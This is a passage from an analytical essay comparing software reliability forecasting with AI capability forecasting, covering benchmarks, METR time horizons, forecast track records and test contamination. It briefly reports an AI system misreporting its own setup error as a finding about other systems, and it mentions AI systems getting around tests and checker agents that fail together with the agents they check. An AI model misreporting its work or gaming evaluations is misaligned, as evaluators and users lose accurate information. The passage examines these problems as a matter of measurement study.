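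Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the measures partly by judgement, and call the result a working method rather than a new definition of reliability. In *New Paper*, a blog post on the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also explain how their broader conclusion could be wrong. Reliability may be improving slowly only compared with accuracy, since a straight line through their results would reach 100 per cent in three years. They doubt that progress will be linear, because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

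They also accept that consistency would matter less if agents rarely failed. They put the accuracy needed for important unsupervised work at between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent. By the failure-free formula, showing even 99.9 per cent would take about 3,000 consecutive successes on tasks drawn from real use. The corrected version of τ-bench has only 26 tasks, and running them repeatedly cannot show how an agent would handle different ones.

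Mistakes in a benchmark can distort these measures too. The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), sent to the American standards agency, explains that an agent looks overconfident when an incorrect answer key marks its right answer wrong. When the researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, nearly every agent's predictability score improved.

A company that uses a second agent to check an unreliable one may miss errors if both are built on the same model. Pan and colleagues cite 2026 research in which such agents tended to fail together, much as separately written versions of a program had in earlier experiments. If the two agents fail on exactly the same tasks, the second will catch none of the first one's errors.

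## What does the history predict for AI capability models?

The history of software reliability growth models suggests five predictions about models of AI capability. The relevant AI research was done to answer other questions, so these predictions are inferences, and any of them could prove false.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Forecasts a few months ahead will be more dependable than distant forecasts or estimates of absolute ability | Distant outcomes fall within forecasters' stated ranges as often as near ones do |
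| Many models will fit past scores about equally well, and only scored forecasts will separate them | The model with the best fit keeps making the best forecasts |
| Agreement between models will not show that they are accurate | Models that share data and assumptions turn out to be right whenever they agree |
| Scores will carry over poorly to different uses | Systems with equal scores do about equally well at most kinds of real work |
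| A new training method will break trends | A trend fitted before a change of method, named in advance, forecasts just as well afterwards |

### Near forecasts, distant forecasts and absolute levels

A small error in the slope of a fitted curve causes a larger prediction error the further an engineer extends the curve. A growth model can therefore predict the next failure well and still be badly wrong about failures a year from now. AI forecasters also extend fitted curves, so their long-range forecasts can have the same problem.

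Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers, predicted benchmark scores about a year ahead.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
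| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |

The median was almost exact on two benchmarks, 7 points too high on one, and 13 and 20 points too low on the others.

Some longer forecasts were much worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent by September. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

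This fits the prediction, but the comparison is loose because different people made the near and distant forecasts. Todd's figure for the end of 2026 was lower than the survey's median for the end of 2025, so some of the error came from the forecaster rather than from how far ahead the forecast was.

Forecasts of METR's time horizon are more like the forecasts in the software record, because they extend a fitted statistical measure. Cotra made one in January 2026 and revised it in February, after Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 very long tasks at least some of the time. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores another set of forecasts, taken from a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that the group published in 2025.

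| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Most forecasters, according to Todd: 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | Too low |
| Todd: 80% horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026 | On track in October | Small so far |
| Cotra, January: 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours, reported in November | Too low |
| Cotra, February: more than 100 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours, reported in November | Too high so far |
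| AI Futures Project: path of the 80% horizon in 2025 | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace | About right, or too high |

The AI Futures Project gives two figures because the graph it first published contained an error. The horizon kept pace with a central path from the group's model but fell well behind the path on the graph. Across all its quantitative predictions, the group estimated that progress was roughly 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. Most of the other forecasts that missed were too low, but adding a fixed amount to every forecast would have made some of them worse. Scored forecasts from Epoch's capability index seem to be much rarer.

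Estimates of absolute ability are even less certain. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12, or 3.6 doublings. That is about 13 months of progress at the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November. The trend is more reliable than any single estimate, because errors common to all the human times cancel out.

Long-range forecasts could be more accurate for AI than they were for software, though the forecasts scored so far don't show this. A program under test fails less often as it improves, so it yields less new failure data, whereas AI researchers can write harder tasks when systems master the old ones. The horizon trend also covers several years and many systems.

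### Several curves through the same scores

Modellers adjust curves to pass close to the data, so quite different curves can fit well and diverge only later. For example, the best score on FrontierMath was 2 per cent when the survey began and 40.7 per cent a year later. One curve through those two points rises by the same number of percentage points each month, while another adds the same amount each month to the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the score.

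The straight line and the log-odds curve both fit perfectly. For nine months later, the line gives 70 per cent and the curve gives 91 per cent, and the actual score was 94. This calculation was made in hindsight, and its result depends heavily on where the curve starts. OpenAI's o3 raised the score to 24 per cent around the time of the survey, and a log-odds curve starting there gives only 55 per cent.

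Todd traces some early underestimates to the mistake of treating a rise from 2 to 4 per cent as equal to one from 10 to 12, rather than one from 10 to 20. An item response model largely avoids this mistake. Going from 2 to 4 per cent multiplies the odds of success by 2.0, from 10 to 20 by 2.3, and from 10 to 12 by only 1.2. This is an advantage of capability models, since a modeller who uses one starts with a more sensible curve.

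The choice between trends in time horizon has mattered at least as much. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, a 3.3-fold rise each year. It noted that they might have doubled every three to five months since 2024, but had only six data points for that period. According to Todd, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the two trends. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, used METR's January 2026 update to argue that the faster trend was real.

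Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 4.9 hours. Extrapolating from there for a year gives 16 hours on the slower trend and 49 on the faster one. The figure reported in November 2026 was about 40 hours, which is 1.3 doublings above the slower forecast and 0.3 below the faster one. METR changed its tasks during the year, but the forecasts are far enough apart that the faster one was probably still closer.

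The prediction is weaker for comparisons between existing systems, because researchers can score rival models on held-back results, as Nguyen and Fithian did, without waiting for new systems. They can't test models of the trend this way, because AI progress has happened only once. Miller showed that a single history of software failures cannot distinguish some types of model, and this result seems to apply here by analogy.

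### When forecasts agree

Several forecasts are better than one only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose k forecasts each have a standard error s, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The standard error of their average is

s√[(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k]

If the errors of seven forecasts each have standard deviation s, the error of their average has standard deviation 0.38s when the errors are independent, but 0.91s when the correlation between them is 0.8. In the second case, the other six forecasts add very little to the first. The nine growth models that all did badly on the SS3 failure data had correlated errors, because they were fitted to the same list of failures with similar assumptions.

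AI forecasters have agreed with one another and still been wrong, too low in some cases and too high in others. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23 per cent by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast from experts, from superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) and from the public. AI had already reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025. On SWE-Bench Verified, the AI 2027 scenario predicted 85 per cent by mid-2025, when the actual score was 74.5 per cent, and the survey predicted 88 per cent by the end of the year, when it was 80.9 per cent.

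These are mostly people's judgements rather than outputs of statistical models, so they test the prediction only indirectly. But they show that groups with different backgrounds can share an error, presumably because the groups read the same benchmark results and extend the same trends.

Epoch's index and METR's horizon have less in common than the growth models did, because they use partly different tasks and estimate difficulty differently. Agreement between them therefore deserves some weight. But METR says its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and many benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can score. If AI improves faster on such tasks than on others, both measures could overstate general progress.

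### From benchmarks to work

An average score depends on how much weight the testers give each kind of task, so someone with a different mix of tasks will see a different average. For the same reason, two offices using the same billing program had very different failure rates.

The clearest test comes from Epoch AI, whose staff gave AI systems tasks from their own regular work, such as planning research projects, designing graphics and analysing data. They graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. In November 2026, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra met an average of 65 per cent of the standard and Claude Fable 5.2 met 82 per cent. The two systems score roughly the same on Epoch's benchmark index, so the 17-point difference could not have been predicted from their index scores.

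A month earlier, the index had been a better guide to performance on Epoch's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* 65 per cent for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which Lee places 2 points apart on the index. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable's next version improved greatly at Epoch's work while Astra's did not improve, and the difference barely showed in the index. But these are two comparisons at one organisation, and different graders might have produced a smaller gap.

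Epoch would have rejected or revised all the work that was scored, so satisfying 65 per cent of the rubric does not mean that a system can do 65 per cent of the job. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the systems it was testing too little text, so 22 per cent of the runs gave no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about those systems' abilities.

Another test of professional work ranked the same two systems in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, chip design and biology, but called it bad at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the best AI to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate. That choice is reasonable for tracking the most advanced systems, but a government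 office would want the fields weighted differently.

Absolute scores carry over even less well. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and web design. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that people compare each AI system's work with a paid professional's and count how often it is at least as good. The best system scored 2.5 per cent when the test appeared in October 2025. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that by July 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3 per cent, Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3 per cent and Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent.

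Those gains also show where the software comparison fails. A billing program's merge operation can be full of faults while its printing works perfectly, whereas an AI system's skills come partly from shared training and tend to improve together. Epoch AI notes that scores on its mathematics and computer-use benchmarks largely rise and fall with scores on research and coding benchmarks. The freelance results also rose with benchmark scores, although better supporting software contributed. A large difference in index scores is therefore probably a fair guide to which system will do better at most work. The prediction from software's history holds better when comparing systems with similar scores, or when judging whether a system's work will be good enough.

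Poor carry-over from benchmarks doesn't always mean that they overstate AI's real-world impact. The 421 forecasters predicted benchmark results fairly well but underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

### New methods and broken trends

A growth curve reflects both the faults in a program and how programmers test and repair it, so it can stop applying when they change their methods. Schneidewind let engineers discard early Shuttle data for this reason, and Yim found that simple curves failed on services whose developers added and removed faults at different rates. Neither case is a controlled experiment, so software provides less evidence for this prediction than for the others.

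The obvious candidate in AI is the growth of reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful attempts. Developers used it to build "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. *METR time horizons now 10x year* links the faster rise in horizons since 2024 to spending on this kind of training. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, one forecaster admits underestimating progress, "especially from reasoning models".

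The LessWrong essay also predicted that the pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing spending. The doubling time reported in November 2026 was 3.6 months, which is still a tenfold rise each year, so the slowdown had not arrived by then. If it comes in 2027, it will be better evidence for the prediction than the acceleration was, because the essay named the cause in advance.

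Explanations after the event are much weaker. Developers introduce new methods all the time, so an analyst who finds a break in a trend can nearly always attribute it to one of them. Several things may also change at once. Latent Space calls GPT-6 Astra OpenAI's "first Stargate and lightly looped supermodel", which refers to both new data centres and a change in the model's design. An outsider can't tell how much each contributed to its scores.

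A change in the pace of progress may affect only some skills. Against Moloch's *AI Radar #31* summarises an Epoch investigation which found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of past trends at writing code to exploit security flaws. It was less clear how much better the system was at finding flaws on a fixed budget, because spending on the search had probably risen sharply. Progress on SWE-Bench Verified was slower than forecasters expected in the same year that growth in time horizons sped up.

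A program has one repair team, but dozens of AI developers adopt new methods at different times, so an industry-wide trend can average out the jumps. Horizons doubled at a fairly steady rate for years while training methods changed. The prediction should therefore be more accurate for one company or one skill than for the industry as a whole. The change in pace after 2024 is evidence that an industry trend can break too, though it does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the change.

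### The case against the precedent

AI researchers have much better data than reliability engineers had. Many systems attempt the same tasks, so a capability model can separate ability from difficulty once a scale is chosen. Jelinski and Moranda could not separate the number of faults from the rate at which each one caused failures. Reliability engineers' failure to estimate the number of faults is therefore not a good reason to reject capability scores.

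AI researchers can also repeat a test on an unchanged system, which reliability engineers could seldom do. Averaging 16 independent runs cuts random error to a quarter of that in a single run, but it does not remove differences in how people run the test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the developer of one 2024 model reported 65 per cent, while Epoch AI averaged 55 per cent over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points. Epoch attributes such gaps to test settings, which benchmark administrators often don't publish. More runs would not have helped a customer decide which of the two figures to use.

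Fast feedback may be the most important difference, because it lets people find out that a capability model forecasts badly while it still matters. The survey's five benchmark forecasts could all be checked within a year, and Cotra could see within two months that her estimate was too low. Jones complained that reliability researchers seemed reluctant to compare predictions with outcomes. AI forecasters, by contrast, have published detailed accounts of their own misses.

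So far they have made little use of this advantage. A u-plot needs a long series of probability distributions, and many AI forecasts give only a median. The outcomes are also related, since one burst of progress can make every forecast for the year too low. Five independent, unbiased forecasts would all be too low only about 3 per cent of the time, but if the same burst affects all five, this could happen nearly half the time. If forecasters published full distributions every few months, they could collect a useful record in a few years and then recalibrate to correct consistent errors.

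The success of item response theory in education is a different kind of evidence, because it concerns the same family of models. Examiners have used it for decades. They can try out questions on large numbers of students, keep them secret until the exam and repeat some later to keep the scale consistent. Their experience shows that a quantity nobody can observe can still support a stable and useful scale, which reliability modellers never achieved with the number of remaining faults.

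The argument supports using capability models to compare AI systems that have taken many of the same tests. It gives less support for extending a trend to future systems, because educational testing places this year's students on a scale and doesn't forecast the next generation's ability. AI researchers also have far fewer test-takers, and many are successive versions of one product.

### Where measuring AI may be harder

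A tester can often check the amount a billing program prints against a specification, but nobody has a comparable specification for "reasoning". El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, write that no rigorous or widely accepted framework defines such capabilities, even in people. They point out that regulators have not filled the gap. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, but does not specify those methods.

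This is a serious problem for claims about general capability, but a much smaller one for claims about mathematics questions with checkable answers. Software failures were not always clearly defined either. Richards had to count whatever an operator called a failure, and useful measurement was still possible.

Leaked questions are a more specific threat. Suppose a system can answer half of a benchmark's questions without having seen them. If it has memorised the answers to 20 per cent of the questions from its training data, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 per cent. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21 on Epoch's scale, the extra 10 points of score would raise the estimated ability by 1.9, about the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Including other benchmarks in the estimate would reduce the effect unless their questions had leaked as well.

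If the same questions have leaked to every system, the capability model may rate those questions as easy and still rank the systems correctly. But it will then predict scores that are too high on new questions. Researchers can largely prevent this by keeping questions private, so leakage is a reason to distrust some benchmarks rather than the whole method.

Developers can tune a system to a test without seeing any of its questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, another chapter of its textbook, distinguishes the ability an examiner wants to measure, the process that generates the questions, and the particular questions on the exam. The value of a system θ to society is

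u(θ) = Σ f(θ)μ(f)

where f(θ) is its performance on task f and μ(f) is how much that task matters, for example how often it comes up in use. In that case μ is effectively an operational profile. A developer who knows the exam questions has a reason to improve f(θ) only on those, and one who knows what kinds of question to expect has a reason to improve only on those kinds.

Keeping the questions secret doesn't fully prevent developers from fitting their systems to a particular exam, because a developer who submits hundreds of systems can learn about the questions from the scores. The chapter describes a remedy called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only when a system beats the previous best by more than a randomly varied margin. Replacing the questions regularly makes leaks less useful, but developers learn more from each new set about the process that generates the questions. To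 prevent this, the examiner has to conceal the process too, or draw the test at random from a much wider range of tasks.

Chance also inflates some high scores. In the chapter's example, 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences and the rest is noise. A system that scores 20 points above average on such a test can be expected to be only about 14 points above average in ability. Announcing only the best of many attempts inflates scores further.

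It is harder to establish how much tuning has distorted AI scores. The textbook reports that companies' scores on a transparency index jumped after the index was first released, because the companies learned which details it counted. Epoch AI says that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-Bench Verified, yet those scores still came in below the forecast. Tuning can be common without greatly affecting every test.

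Reliability engineers have seen a mild version of this problem. The National Research Council noted it in programs whose developers keep working until every automated test passes. AI developers have more to gain from a good score, and their systems can get around a test in ways that no programmer planned. Private tests would help, but outsiders could not check the answer keys for errors.
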